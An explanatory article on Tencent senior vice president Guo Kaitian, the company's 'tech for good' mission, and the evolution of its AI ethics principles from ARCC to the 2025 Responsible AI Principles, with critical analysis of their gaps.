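# Guo Kaitian of Tencent, "tech for good" and corporate AI ethics in China

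## Guo Kaitian's role at Tencent and his public statements

Guo Kaitian (郭凯天), also known as Leon Guo, is a senior vice president of Tencent, the Chinese internet company behind the messaging app WeChat. He chairs the company's charitable foundation and Tencent Research Institute (腾讯研究院), its in-house policy and social research body, which has produced much of Tencent's writing on AI ethics. Tencent was founded in 1998 and has traded on the Hong Kong stock exchange since 2004. It reports more than a billion users of its communication and social platforms in *腾讯可持续社会价值报告 2025* (2025), its report on its social work. The company also sells games, digital content, marketing, cloud computing and financial technology. Its mission statement pairs value for users with "tech for good" (科技向善), which Tencent Research Institute's *Tech for Good* defines as developing and using technology "for a good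 rather than bad purpose".

### Career and posts

Most public information about Guo's career comes from *GUO Kaitian (Leon Guo)*, a two-paragraph profile on Tencent's website. He took a bachelor's degree in law at Zhongnan University of Economics and Law, later obtained a legal qualification, and joined Tencent in 2002. Since September 2007 he has overseen public policy, legal affairs, information security, marketing and public relations, administration, infrastructure projects and procurement. Tencent also credits him with establishing the Tencent Charity Foundation and leading the formation of the research institute, but gives no date for either.

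The foundation was active by the year Guo took on these duties. In 2007 it and Tencent launched an online platform for public fundraising, one of the first of its kind, according to the award citation in the World Internet Conference's *2025 WIC Distinguished Contribution Award* (2026).

Guo probably still holds all his posts in late 2026, but this is unconfirmed. A July 2026 copy of Tencent's undated profile lists him as senior vice president and chairman of both bodies, and a search found neither a later confirmation nor any news of a departure. The heading of HKUST's profile, *Mr. Kaitian GUO (Leon Guo)*, gives his title as "Senior Executive Vice President", a higher grade at Tencent. This is probably a slip, because the text below it repeats the company's biography almost word for word and gives "Senior Vice President".

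### The institute, and one executive with two jobs

Guo chairs the institute and Si Xiao (司晓, Jason Si), a Tencent vice president with a doctorate in law, directs it. Si oversees Tencent's industry analysis and policy research on the digital economy, platform governance and frontier technology, according to the Chinese University of Hong Kong law faculty's biography, *Jason Si*. He started the institute's "tech for good" project, edits the journal *Internet Frontiers* and organised the compilation of an index of China's digital development. His outside positions include a council seat at the China Law Society and a professorship at Zhongnan University of Economics and Law, where Guo studied. Both men are therefore lawyers by training, which may help explain why an internet company's research body spends so much of its effort on rules and governance, though neither man's biography gives this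 reason.

Besides publishing research, the institute runs surveys, an annual forum on "tech for good" and an innovation award. Tencent does not say in its profile of Guo whether the chairman chooses topics, sees drafts before publication or sets the budget.

More unusually, Guo chairs the institute while also overseeing Tencent's public policy, legal and public relations work. Tencent lists "public policies" among his duties, which is roughly what other companies call government relations. It involves following draft laws, answering officials and arguing for rules the company can accept. His legal department deals with the rules once they are in force, and his public relations staff protect the company's reputation. An institute that studies how society should govern platforms and AI has a different job, at least formally, because its researchers may come to favour a rule that their employer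 would prefer to avoid. If they concluded that regulators should order outside audits of recommendation algorithms, their chairman would also be the executive responsible for putting Tencent's case to those regulators, and for the lawyers and press officers who would have to deal with the paper once a critic quoted it.

One argument for the arrangement is that senior managers can easily ignore a research group that has no ally among them. Guo also has authority over contracts, security procedures and purchasing, where a recommendation about ethics could become a working rule. Officials who consult the company may get better proposals if its lobbyists talk to its researchers. But outside readers cannot tell from the institute's name on the cover whether a paper is research or advocacy. They have reason to read its proposals on AI regulation as the work of an interested party, though the proposals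 may still be sound. The conflict of interest would exist whoever held Guo's posts, and no evidence has turned up that he ever stopped or altered a study.

Guo's listed duties do not include building AI systems. *马化腾与广东省委书记黄坤明座谈，腾讯首席 AI 科学家姚顺雨露面* (杨, 2026), a report for the technology news site DoNews, describes how Tencent reorganised its work on large models in December 2025 and put much of it under Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher. As chief AI scientist, Yao reports to Tencent's president, Martin Lau. As head of the AI infrastructure and large language model departments, he reports to Lu Shan, who runs the technology and engineering group. Guo is in neither reporting line. Any influence he has on how Tencent trains or releases a model would presumably come through legal, security or policy review, and an organisation chart cannot show how much weight those reviews carry.

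### What Guo has said himself

A search for Guo's own words on technology and ethics found one signed text, an essay from 2022. The search was incomplete. It handled Chinese names poorly and did not cover speeches at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai or the Digital China events, or prefaces to the institute's books, where a chairman's views would be most likely to appear. Guo may well have said more, but for now an account of his views has to rely on the essay alone.

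Tencent announced the "Human Tech Tree" at the tenth anniversary of the WE Summit, a yearly event at which it invites scientists to speak to the public. The project is meant to map the history of science and technology as a tree whose branches grow apart and cross but share a root. Guo explains and argues for the project in *Tencent’s Senior VP on the “Human Tech Tree” and What it Means*. Tencent introduces the piece as if it were an interview, for which Guo "sat down to share his thoughts", but prints it as an article under his byline. As with most executives' articles, it is hard to know how much of the wording is his own.

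Guo begins with the idea that people build on earlier discoveries and that breakthroughs often come from combining fields. He writes that recording this history is too large a job for any one company, so Tencent had begun working with two bodies of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Institute for the History of Natural Sciences and the National Science Library. The partners would extract key information from billions of academic papers and patents and use AI and immersive display technology to present it visually. Tencent also planned a museum of science and technology at Qianhai in Shenzhen, with four permanent exhibitions, a cinema and an interactive online tour.

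Guo then explains why a company should get involved. He calls climate change and sustainable development "fundamental and existential problems" and says society increasingly has to look to scientists for help with them. He describes Tencent's support for science over the previous decade, through the WE Summit and the Xplorer Prize for researchers, as "part of our commitment to creating tech for good". This is the only point in the essay where he uses the slogan, and here it means paying for science and bringing it to the public. He does not take up the second half of the institute's own definition, which is about building social responsibility into products and preventing misuse.

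Guo mentions AI twice in the essay, both times as a tool. It appears once as a way to visualise the tree and once in a list of Tencent's skills, with games, digital content and cloud computing, that would make the online tour possible. He does not mention any risks from AI, principles for its design or rules for governing it, and he does not include it among the problems he calls existential.

Guo's 2022 essay is weak evidence of his views on AI governance. It celebrates science at a science festival and is partly a museum brochure, so readers would not expect it to cover the subject. Tencent's chief executive had been speaking publicly about the dangers of AI since at least 2018, so Guo could have discussed them, but he was writing about something else. The essay shows only that he was willing to put his name to "tech for good" as a description of corporate support for science. The search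 found no statement by him on AI safety, regulation or the ethics of Tencent's own products. The institute's publications cannot stand in for one, since a chairman does not necessarily hold every view that his researchers publish.

### Who else speaks for Tencent

Other executives have made most of the public statements. The most prominent is Pony Ma (马化腾, Ma Huateng), Tencent's co-founder, chairman and chief executive. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in September 2018, he warned that AI would bring unprecedented challenges and that traditional security methods would have to change to meet them (Xu, 2018, *Tencent's Pony Ma Calls For New AI Safeguards at Global Industry Forum*). Tencent Research Institute credits Ma with the company's four requirements for AI (that it be available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable) and Si with their English label, ARCC.

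Ma also signed the internal letter that renewed Tencent's mission around the slogan, according to Pandaily's *Tencent Renews Company Mission and Vision*. He repeated the slogan in an audio-only address to a later Shanghai conference, while Beijing was putting pressure on the large technology companies. Feng, in *Tencent boss Pony Ma promotes ‘tech for good’ at Shanghai AI conference*, took the appearance as a possible sign that the government viewed Ma favorably. In *Pony Ma* (Ma, 2023), an extract from a longer article on the mission, he recalls an employee who collapsed and died on a morning jog, and traces his interest in helping people quickly find first-aid equipment and trained helpers to that death.

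Ma's reported remarks on AI in 2026 were mostly about catching up. According to 杨, he told the shareholders' meeting in May that Tencent was like a passenger who thought he had boarded a boat a year earlier, found that it leaked, and now had room to stand but not yet to sit. Ma also handled government relations at the most senior level, speaking for the company, with Yao beside him, when Guangdong's Communist Party secretary, Huang Kunming, visited Tencent's headquarters on 8 October. The report of the visit names no one else from Tencent, but it is short and does not establish whether Guo attended.

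Si Xiao speaks for the institute in public. On 26 May 2026 he gave a keynote at a forum where the institute and the University of Hong Kong's law faculty brought together more than 300 people to discuss life with AI, including its effects on organisations and jobs (HKU Faculty of Law, *AI&S (AI & Society) Forum 2026*, 2026).

Executives with quite different jobs have used the same language. In *Use of technology must be responsible, benefit the people*, Lau (2019) explains the phrase "AI for Good", which he had presented at a summit in Dubai as Tencent's mission applied to AI. Seng Yee Lau was then chairman of Tencent's group marketing and global brands, not its president. In *When Tech Meets Social Innovation*, Chen (2025) argues that companies should make social innovation part of their corporate strategy. Caitlyn Chen heads Sustainable Social Value, the division Tencent created in 2021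 to carry out the "tech for good" mission.

The most recent of these speakers is Xi Dan (奚丹), a senior vice president like Guo and Tencent's chief talent officer. On 4 November 2026 he addressed the forum for internet entrepreneurs at the Wuzhen summit, the annual meeting of the World Internet Conference in eastern China. 财闻's *腾讯奚丹：AI时代更考验企业和企业家的视野与责任担当* (2026), the fuller of two press accounts, takes its headline from his claim that the AI era is a harder test of the vision and responsibility of companies and entrepreneurs. He argued that AI had moved from innovation inside technology companies to mass use and might rewrite everything. He said Tencent would hold to "tech for good" and to a newer formula, "people first, AI for good" (以人为本，AI向善).

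Xi gave that formula two parts. The first was that people are the measure of AI's development, so it should be built to expand what they can do and are worth. He cited Tencent's use of AI in social networking, payments, employment and public services, and according to 财闻 the company's measures to widen access already reach older people, rural children and women. The second was that Tencent and other companies had benefited from decades of state spending on China's internet infrastructure, so leading technology companies should now take the main responsibility for investing in AI infrastructure and researching core technologies. In *腾讯集团高级副总裁奚丹：头部企业要从AI受益者转为共建者*, published by Beijing Business Today, 魏 and 鲁 (2026) add his reasoning that AI infrastructure takes more forms than older infrastructure, its technology changes faster, and commercial use drives it more strongly. Xi said Tencent had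 raised its capital spending in 2026 by more than the market expected and would keep prioritising computing power and data centres.

Tencent needs the data centres to compete, so Xi was describing as a responsibility something the business had strong reasons to do anyway. The help for older people and rural children fits the slogan better, but he gave no figures for it in either account, and neither reports him discussing model testing, misuse prevention or regulation. The reporters also don't explain why Tencent sent its head of personnel to speak on AI and social responsibility, a subject closer to Guo's portfolio than to Xi's.

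## What Tencent means by "tech for good"

### From research project to company mission

"Tech for good" began as Si Xiao's research project, which Tencent Research Institute dates from 2017, and Tencent made it part of the company's mission about two years later. *Jason 个人信息* (2026), the Chinese University of Hong Kong's biography of Si, describes the project's aim as a healthy interaction between technology and society. Zhang Zhidong (张志东, Tony Zhang), a Tencent co-founder, was an early advocate. *Tony Zhang*, Tencent Research Institute's undated introduction to the project, quotes him in its heading as saying that tech for good "is product ability". He presumably meant that doing good is a product-making skill that a company has to learn like any other.

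The phrase soon appeared in the company's own publications. In *腾讯企业社会责任报告 2017* (2019), Tencent's social responsibility report for 2017, another co-founder, Chen Yidan (陈一丹), used it as the title of his foreword. In the report for 2018, *腾讯二十 向善而行*, Pony Ma wrote that he hoped "tech for good" would become part of the company's vision and mission. He added that people should use technology well, avoid abusing it and stop its malicious use. Ma then took the idea to China's annual political meetings in March 2019. According to Seng Yee Lau, he submitted seven motions there, the most important of which called for promoting technology ethics and "following the path of Tech for Good".

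On 11 November 2019, its twenty-first anniversary, Tencent adopted the mission it translates as "Value for Users, Tech for Good". In the full text, printed in Tencent's *腾讯社会责任报告 2019*, the company puts user value first and promises to build social responsibility into its products and services. It also promises to promote technological innovation and cultural heritage, help industries upgrade and support society's sustainable development. Ding (2019), in *Tencent Marks Anniversary by Touting Its Tech as Good for Society*, noted that Tencent's social programmes were already relying more on the company's own technology, including AI that helped police find abducted children.

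The mission's wording is broad enough to cover almost anything a large internet company does. Elsewhere in the same report, Tencent says choosing tech for good also means refusing to do certain things, but the mission lists only things to do.

### Spreading benefits and preventing misuse

Under the institute's definition, a company should "fully unleash the potential of new technology to benefit most people" and also prevent misuse. Spreading benefits usually fits a company's plans to grow, since a payment service or a medical tool does more good the more people use it. But preventing misuse may mean adding checks that annoy customers, holding back a feature or turning down a sale.

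These aims conflict over deepfakes, which are realistic but false images, video or audio made with AI. Hao (2020), in *The owner of WeChat thinks deepfakes could actually be good*, reported that a Tencent white paper on AI called the technology "highly creative and groundbreaking" and urged regulators to be prudent. Early restrictions could limit fraud but also hold back new uses in film or medicine, and the definition gives no way to decide which matters more. Tencent gave more weight to the benefits, and as a seller of AI and digital content it stood to gain from light regulation.

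The white paper was almost certainly *Massive Intelligence*, which Si launched at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in 2020. Tencent Research Institute describes it as Tencent's first comprehensive white paper on AI, covering research, applications and the future economy. It is separate from the institute's "Tech for Good" book and white papers. An incomplete search did not find the authors, dates or main claims of the book and white papers, or whether Guo contributed to them, such as by writing a preface.

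### The argument and its weak points

Tencent has made its case in pieces, over several years of forewords and staff letters. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Technology is a capability, which people can use well or badly.
2. Using it for good is a choice.
3. A company's long-term value depends on the value it creates for society.
4. A company should therefore pursue good ends through the design of its products, and not only through charity.

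The contrast between capability and choice comes from a letter by senior managers in Tencent's report for 2020, *责任升级 价值共生*. It rightly avoids assuming that new technology improves life by itself, but it also implies, less convincingly, that a technology is neutral until somebody uses it. Engineers who rank a video feed by watch time favour some uses over others before any user makes a choice. Seng Yee Lau had rejected "neutral technology" in 2019, and Tencent moved closer to his view in its 2025 social value report, where it acknowledged that AI is not good by nature and assigned the main responsibility to the people who develop it.

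Calling good a choice also leaves open who decides what is good. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, addresses this in an essay in the 2025 report. He writes that deciding whom a charity should help first is a value judgement, and that AI can calculate matches but cannot settle what matters more. He wants beneficiaries, professional bodies and the company to decide together, because an AI system on a large platform quickly repeats any mistake its makers made in defining the problem. His example is an earthquake warning that Tencent, seismology bureaus and equipment makers brought to classroom screens. Joint design would be much harder for a news feed or a game, because hardly anyone objects to earthquake warnings, while users, parents and advertisers want different things from a feed or a game.

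In 2019, Tencent created a staff award for social responsibility that used a more official standard. One of its five criteria was public benefit, which judges assessed partly by whether a project agreed with "the direction of the times" and the national interest. A company that defines good partly in this way will find it hard to use that definition to question what the state asks of it.

Competition also limits the choice. In 凤凰网科技's *腾讯28周年司庆讲话全文* (2026), notes of a management talk for Tencent's November 2026 anniversary, the company's leaders call embracing AI a matter of life and death and warn that a company that does not invest now may never get another chance to take part. Managers who believe this can still choose how to build AI, but they have largely ruled out waiting.

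#### Does doing good pay?

The argument depends mainly on the claim that social value supports long-term commercial value. In their 2021 letter, the managers compare the company to a tree that needs deeper roots in society as it grows taller. Tencent later described a "flywheel" in which innovation improves products, products bring feedback from society, and the resulting trust helps the business grow.

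Some of Tencent's products seem to work like this. WeChat's payment service warns users about suspicious accounts and blocks some transfers, which protects people's savings and gives them a reason to keep paying through WeChat. Tencent says 12 million small merchants have benefited from the service's free or cheap payment-code signs, and these merchants are also customers. But Tencent chose these examples and does not estimate how much they added to profit. Martin Lau wrote in the 2019 report that the company had done more things that "don't make money", such as digital preservation for museums and research on food, energy and water. This work may improve Tencent's reputation, but it is funded by profits from other businesses.

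The claim is weakest where a harmful feature earns money and the people using it don't mind. A child who plays for longer and spends more adds to a game's revenue, at least for a while, and is unlikely to leave in protest. The parents bear much of the burden. Tencent has taken steps here that probably lose it some income, such as using face recognition to check players it suspects of being minors. When children got round this by using their grandparents' accounts, it extended the checks to accounts registered to people over 60, which now need a face scan for every top-up once they have spent 1,000 yuan in a month. The same report mentions that governments were regulating digital products more strictly, so it is hard to know how much of this Tencent did because of its mission and how much because of the law.

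Social value seems to support profit sometimes, but Tencent has not shown that it generally does. Where it does not, the argument gives a company no reason to act. Adding the moral premise that a company owes the public some restraint, even at a loss, would fix this. Tencent's managers come close to that premise in the 2021 letter, which makes social wellbeing the "primary goal" of the organisation's development. But they do not explain who would decide whether a business unit had to give up revenue for that goal, or what shareholders had agreed to.

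The conclusion about product design holds up better, partly because it does not depend on the claim about profit. Ma wrote in the 2019 report that tech for good must enter lines of code, products and services. A default setting on a service with a billion users can easily matter more than a donation. In September 2025, for example, WeChat stopped reclaiming long-inactive accounts so that families could keep the messages and posts of relatives who had died. Tencent says reclaiming them would have cut its running costs. Such decisions also depend on what staff know to look for, and Tencent Research Institute's project page includes a remark that most data scientists have had too little ethical training.

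### Philanthropy, the law and AI safety

Tencent has never fully separated the slogan from philanthropy. Chen Yidan, who started the company's foundation, called online charity the highest good among the many dimensions of tech for good. Guo's reported remarks also lean towards charity. In the 2018 report, which lists him as secretary of Tencent's Communist Party committee, he speaks about poverty relief. 环球网's *中国互联网公益峰会组委会主席郭凯天:数字有新益,到底新在哪、益在哪?* (2022) reports his argument that digital technology lowers the cost of doing good. A donation can leave the donor's business unchanged, whereas Zhang's "product ability" requires the company to change what it sells.

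"Tech for good" also means doing more than the law requires. In its 2019 report, Tencent divided its duties to each group into what it must do, should do and is willing to do. Towards the government, it must operate honestly within the law and pay tax, should carry out national policies, and is willing to help solve social problems. A product change that the law already requires is poor evidence of a voluntary mission.

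AI safety is the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. It is narrower than tech for good and in some ways more demanding. A sign-language translator for deaf users fits the slogan well even if its makers do no safety research beyond ordinary testing. A very capable model could be useful to millions of people and still be unsafe. Human control became one of Tencent's stated conditions in the November 2026 talk, along with benefit to humanity and support for human creativity. According to 凤凰网科技, the leaders gave these conditions as their reason for investing heavily in AI, and added that the world needs many different AI systems for AI to be safe.

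### Digital responsibility in 2020

Tencent's first detailed attempt to turn the slogan into product standards was digital responsibility (数字责任). In 2020 the institute and the departments for social responsibility, user research and design, and company culture set up what Tencent called China's first scheme for assessing products in this way. They used four criteria:

| Criterion | What Tencent asks of a product |
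|---|---|
| Safety | It protects users' privacy and online transactions. Tencent treats this as the minimum. |
| Inclusion | It works on different devices and for different groups of people, with the aim of closing the digital divide. |
| Wellbeing | It does not harm users' physical or mental health, and it contributes to a healthy online environment. |
| Friendliness | Users find it considerate when they start, use and stop using it, and when something goes wrong. |

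In his foreword to the 2018 report, Ma called digitalisation the greatest public good of the age. Two years later, Tencent cited that report for the claim that *responsible* digitalisation is the greatest public good. The added word suggests that Tencent's emphasis was moving from spreading technology towards preventing harm. In December 2020 the company also showed its staff a film in which ordinary users and scholars talked about their worries over digital products.

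The criteria are more useful than the mission statement because a designer can apply them to a particular screen or feature. The wellbeing criterion is most likely to cost Tencent money, since it could count against a game or feed that people use too much. But Tencent describes the scheme without giving a pass mark or explaining what happens to a product that fails. The scheme also assesses products by their effects on users, so it could miss harm to other people, such as the victim of a false video that its viewers enjoy. Tencent also planned a digital responsibility index that other organisations could use.

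### The social value division in 2021

On 19 April 2021 Tencent announced its sustainable social value (可持续社会价值) strategy, a division of the same name and an initial investment of 50 billion yuan. Xinhua's *Tencent announces 50 bln yuan of investment in public welfare* (2021) valued the investment at about US$7.66 billion. Tencent's senior managers traced the decision to the pandemic, when almost 12,000 employees in 95 teams were commended for working on tools such as health codes and online meetings. The announcement also came while Beijing was tightening its control of internet platforms.

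The strategy became a foundation of the company alongside consumer internet and industrial internet services, and managers told every core business to include it in its plans. The division was to combine donations with projects that could sustain themselves. Its laboratories would develop an idea and, once it was mature, spin it off as a separate studio. One early project was emergency care for heart attacks. Tencent says its first-aid tool now connects 945,000 volunteers and more than 27,000 defibrillators, but these figures do not measure how many people survived because of it.

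Tencent assigned the first 50 billion yuan to basic science, education, rural development, carbon neutrality, food, energy and water, public emergencies, technology for older people, and digital philanthropy. These are serious causes, and most were also national priorities. They all aim to spread benefits, and they include no programme for studying or reducing harm from Tencent's own games, feeds or AI, so that work stayed with the business units that earn money from those products.

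### "AI for good"

By the time of its 2025 social value report, Tencent was calling AI for good (AI向善) the "inevitable extension" of tech for good. It had also defined the phrase, which Seng Yee Lau used in 2019, to mean that developers should start from human needs, keep AI's capabilities and values in line with human wellbeing, and apply AI in ways that serve society. Tencent accepts that companies cannot ensure this alone, and calls for regulation, public scrutiny and user participation alongside corporate self-discipline.

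Ma gives his own version in a foreword to the report. On 7 August 2026, 快科技's *马化腾最新发言曝光* (2026) repeated most of it but presented it as an internal speech that a social media account had made public. Because the wording is so close, the foreword, which he signed, is the safer source for what he thinks.

He makes three points. The first is equality of access, meaning that AI should benefit as many ordinary people as possible. He argues that little real innovation will follow if only a thousand people can use it, but that society as a whole will become more capable if a hundred million or a billion people use it, adapt it and respond to it. Second, he calls safety "invisible infrastructure". Risks may be hidden in bias, algorithms or misuse, so developers need red lines and a system for responding to problems, much as a road needs guardrails and signs. Third, he sees inclusion as the beginning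 of public trust and wants AI to start with the needs of vulnerable people. One example is a WeChat feature that amplifies the sound frequencies that users with hearing loss struggle to hear.

Equality of access, as Ma describes it, is also a plan for selling Tencent's products. He wants to reach more than a billion people through WeChat, cheap models in a range of sizes, and WorkBuddy, an AI agent that carries out office tasks from plain instructions. 快科技 reports that he attends almost every core product meeting for WorkBuddy. The plan may well help people who could not otherwise afford or operate AI, but because the public's interest and Tencent's coincide here, it does not test whether the company would put the public's interest first.

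His plans for WeChat are a better test. Ma expects each user to be able to "raise" agents with a personality, a memory and the feel of a living person, and he suggests that older people and farmers may already find a "new companion" in Yuanbao, Tencent's AI assistant. Lonely users might welcome such an agent and also come to depend on it. The 2020 wellbeing criterion could then require Tencent to make it less engaging. Ma does not discuss this in the foreword.

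## Tencent's AI ethics principles from ARCC to 2026

### From four questions to ARCC

Tencent's four AI principles, ARCC, began as questions that Pony Ma raised on 17 September 2018, near the end of his speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. *2018 世界人工智能大会部分嘉宾演讲内容整理分享* (CDA数据分析师, 2018), a collection of speeches from the event, includes the text. Ma asked whether algorithms could become transparent and explainable, how people could keep AI from harming individuals or humanity as a whole, and whether a specific person would still have to take responsibility for its decisions. He also asked whether as many people as possible could use AI, and whether it could fix its own vulnerabilities quickly enough to be safe and reliable. He gave no answers and said he hoped to start a discussion. *Business leaders have their say on AI* (Zhang, 2018) also describes these points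 as questions.

Ma made firmer proposals in March 2019, when he raised technology ethics with China's national legislature. According to Huanqiu (2019), he wanted regulators to write ethics rules with companies, academics and the public, and to support ethics reviews and self-regulation within the industry. He also called for safety standards for AI applications and a shared global framework on AI ethics.

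Si Xiao turned Ma's questions into principles. He translated them into English, rearranged them so that their initials spelled ARCC, and pronounced it "ark". Tencent Research Institute explains that the name refers to Noah's Ark because AI needs an "ethical ark" to develop safely. The earliest dated uses of the name found are from May 2019. That month, Si presented the principles to an international audience in the World Economic Forum's *These rules could save humanity from the threat of rogue AI* (2019), and Seng Yee Lau used the same wordplay in a Chinese article for Huanqiu (2019). Si wrote that Ma had proposed an "ethical framework" in late 2018, which overstates what were four open questions.

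Guo Kaitian has no documented part in any of this work. He may have approved it as the institute's chairman, but Tencent does not say when he took that post.

### The four principles

The fullest dated version of ARCC is in Tencent Research Institute's *Tencent AI and ethics*, slides from April 2020.

"Available" means that as many people as possible should be able to use AI and share its benefits. The principle also covers respect for human dignity, rights and cultural diversity, and the idea that AI should add to people's wisdom and creativity. It requires algorithms to be fair, so developers need accurate, current and representative data and must look for and remove bias. The institute suggests they could do this through impact assessments, audits and ethics reviews. Si's example of wider access was Miying, a Tencent system that examined medical scans in hundreds of local hospitals and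 referred suspicious ones to specialists.

"Reliable" covers safety, security and privacy. Developers should test a system rigorously enough to form reasonable expectations of its performance, protect it against cyberattacks and prevent misuse of personal data. Ma had asked whether AI could repair itself, but the institute gave that job to developers. Si gave the example of Tencent's self-driving cars, which had covered more than a thousand kilometres on a closed site before receiving a licence for public roads in Shenzhen. A busy taxi might cover that distance in a few days, so "reasonable expectations" means little without a numerical standard.

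The "comprehensible" principle addresses the "black box" problem, in which even developers often cannot tell why a neural network produced a particular result. The institute wants companies to give explanations suited to the audience, not to publish the whole algorithm. A regulator might need technical details, while a customer needs a plain account of a decision. This is sensible, because a rejected loan applicant would learn very little from source code. Users should also know a system's purpose and limits, be able to challenge its decisions, and get a remedy if it harms them. But the institute wants explanations only "where appropriate" and lists intellectual property among the things to consider, which gives companies wide discretion over what to withhold.

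"Controllable" means that humans keep effective control of AI and take responsibility for it. Developers should define where AI may be used and ensure that its benefits "substantially outweigh the controllable risks". Read literally, that test leaves out uncontrollable risks, though this may just be loose translation. The institute also calls for unspecified precautions to ensure that any future artificial general intelligence (AI with broad, human-level abilities) or superintelligence (AI far beyond them) serves humanity. Si wrote in 2019 that fears of human extinction should not stop people from pursuing new technology.

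### Ethics by design

The institute applies the principles through "ethics by design", which means dealing with ethical problems while building a system instead of checking for them at the end. It extends privacy by design, the practice of building data protection into a product from the start. Under this approach, developers should design for users' wellbeing and rights, fair algorithms and people's right to know how a system affects them. The institute's one technical example is federated learning, which trains a shared model on data held in separate places, such as several hospitals, without collecting all the records in one place. The slides don't list checks that a team must pass or name anyone with the power to stop a project.

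ARCC also belongs to a larger plan for "rebuilding trust in digital society", which has three levels:

- Trust in technology, which depends on ARCC and on several layers of governance.
- Individual happiness, which depends on digital wellbeing and on people developing alongside machines.
- Social sustainability, which means using technology for social good and including everyone in its benefits.

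The levels overlap, since "available" already covers human wellbeing. Distinguishing them is still useful because a system can do well on one and badly on another. For example, a video app could be secure and easy to understand but still keep teenagers awake late into the night.

Si placed ARCC at the light-touch end of a range of rules, alongside social conventions and self-regulation. He did not claim that ethical principles were enough, and expected that binding standards, regulations, criminal law and international law would also be needed.

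### An illustration: face checks on older players' accounts

Tencent uses face checks, meant to keep children off their grandparents' game accounts, after 1,000 yuan of spending in a month. These checks are a good test of how the four principles work together. This analysis is an illustration, not Tencent's own assessment.

Under the "available" principle, an older person who enjoys a game should be able to keep paying for it. A face scan is harder for someone with poor eyesight, unsteady hands or an old phone, and the rule singles people out by age. The software also has to recognise older faces as accurately as younger ones.

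To be reliable, the scan has to accept the real account holder, reject children and protect the facial images. Even if it matched faces perfectly, a grandparent could scan their own face and hand the phone back to a child. Children also tricked their parents into passing scans, so Tencent added spoken and written warnings when players paid.

To make the check comprehensible, Tencent would tell the player why the scan had appeared, what would happen to the image and how to contest a refusal. It could reasonably keep quiet about how the software detects a photograph held up to the camera. Even publishing the limit has a drawback, because a child who knows it can stop at 1,000 yuan. For the system to be controllable, an employee should be responsible for wrongful refusals and able to reverse them, and Tencent should not reuse the scans for purposes such as advertising.

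The principles conflict when Tencent has to decide how strict the scan should be. Suppose that 100,000 of these accounts reach the limit in a month and that children are using 10,000 of them. All the figures here are invented:

| Setting | Children turned away | Older players wrongly turned away |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 9,500 (95%) | 1,800 (2%) |
| Strict | 9,900 (99%) | 4,500 (5%) |

The strict setting stops another 400 children and wrongly refuses another 2,700 older players. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the spending does and how easily a refused player can appeal. ARCC does not provide an answer, because the institute does not rank the four principles. The rule that benefits should outweigh risks comes closest to settling conflicts between them, but the institute does not explain how to count benefits and risks, or what to do when one group benefits and another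 bears the risks.

Others have ranked their principles. Isaac Asimov ranked his Three Laws of Robotics so that a robot must disobey a command to hurt someone, though Si began his 2019 article by dismissing the laws as out of date. At the conference where Ma asked his four questions, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, called safety and controllability the "highest principle" of AI, according to CDA数据分析师. A ranking would not decide every case, because protecting children from overspending and protecting older people's facial data could both count as safety.

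### Value alignment and large models

In 2020 the institute had described the goal of ethics by design as "value-aligned" AI. Value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values and intentions, became a bigger part of its work after chatbots spread. In January 2024 it published a report on the security and ethics of large models, the general-purpose systems behind those chatbots. The institute's co-authors included Tencent's Hunyuan model team and Zhuque security lab, a Tsinghua University school and a Zhejiang University lab, according to ChinAI's *Tencent Research Institute releases Large Model Security & Ethics Report* (2024).

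Much of the 2024 report dealt with conventional security. Anderson (2024), in *Tencent Report*, notes the institute's advice on protecting source code and development environments. Jeff Ding mentions in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* that the institute also highlighted the Open Worldwide Application Security Project's list of ten critical vulnerabilities in language models. Security differs from alignment, since a model protected from thieves and hackers can still give harmful advice to an ordinary user.

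Tencent Research Institute's *2024大模型十大趋势* (July 2024), which has Si on its editorial board, calls alignment an important competitive strength for large-model products and says it matters for the future of general AI. The commercial argument is partly right, since customers want a model that follows instructions and doesn't embarrass them. But they will notice everyday mistakes much sooner than a rare and serious failure, so competition may do little to prevent the dangers that ARCC's precautions for superintelligence were meant to address. The report also lists a growing market for machines that offer emotional companionship, where a product can sell well because people find it hard to stop using.

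Two months later, Tencent's institute published a report on AI and sustainable development. It presented the report as a new framework for "human-machine symbiosis", a term it had used in the ARCC slides.

### The Responsible AI Principles

Tencent now has a newer list, the five Responsible AI Principles. The earliest dated copy found is in the company's environmental, social and governance (ESG) report for 2025, which Tencent (2026) published on 9 April. The version on Tencent's website is undated. Tencent's *Environmental, Social and Governance Report 2022* (2023) already had a section on responsible AI.

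In the five principles, Tencent says that:

1. AI should always serve humanity, in line with the "tech for good" mission.
2. The company keeps improving its management of risks to privacy, data security and algorithmic fairness, and of misuse.
3. It has a system for finding and responding to risks during research, deployment and operation, with "safety red lines".
4. It tells users what AI can and cannot do, with clear explanations or labels.
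5. It works with others on technical standards and responsible development.

Tencent does not explain how the new list relates to ARCC. The two overlap a good deal, but each has things that the other lacks:

| ARCC in 2020 | Closest Responsible AI Principles | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Available | 1 and 2 | Fairness remains. The goal of giving as many people as possible access to AI is gone. |
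| Reliable | 2 and 3 | Privacy and security remain. Tencent adds risk response at every stage, but no longer mentions rigorous testing. |
| Comprehensible | 4 | Users still learn about a system's limits. Their right to challenge decisions and get a remedy is gone. |
| Controllable | 1 and 3 | Tencent adds red lines. It no longer mentions human control, human responsibility or superintelligence. |
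| No equivalent principle | 5 | Tencent adds cooperation on standards. |

The new list is more practical than ARCC, which describes what AI in general should be like. Most of the new principles describe things that Tencent says it already does. A red line is also stronger than a promise to weigh benefits against risks, because it rules something out whatever the benefits. But Tencent does not say what its red lines are. A useful one might forbid the release of any model that gives workable instructions for making a biological weapon, and specify the test for this.

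The ESG report covers some of what the list leaves out. In it, Tencent says it uses AI in more than 700 product applications and describes how it oversees them. An AI Technical Committee of technical leads from across the business assesses the security of AI projects and has working groups on evaluation, trustworthy AI and recommendation algorithms. Staff also red-team systems, attacking them to find weaknesses. To align models with ethical standards, engineers use supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards it for better ones. Technical, security, operations and legal staff review a model before launch, and Tencent then monitors its accuracy, stability and fairness with automated checks and manual sampling.

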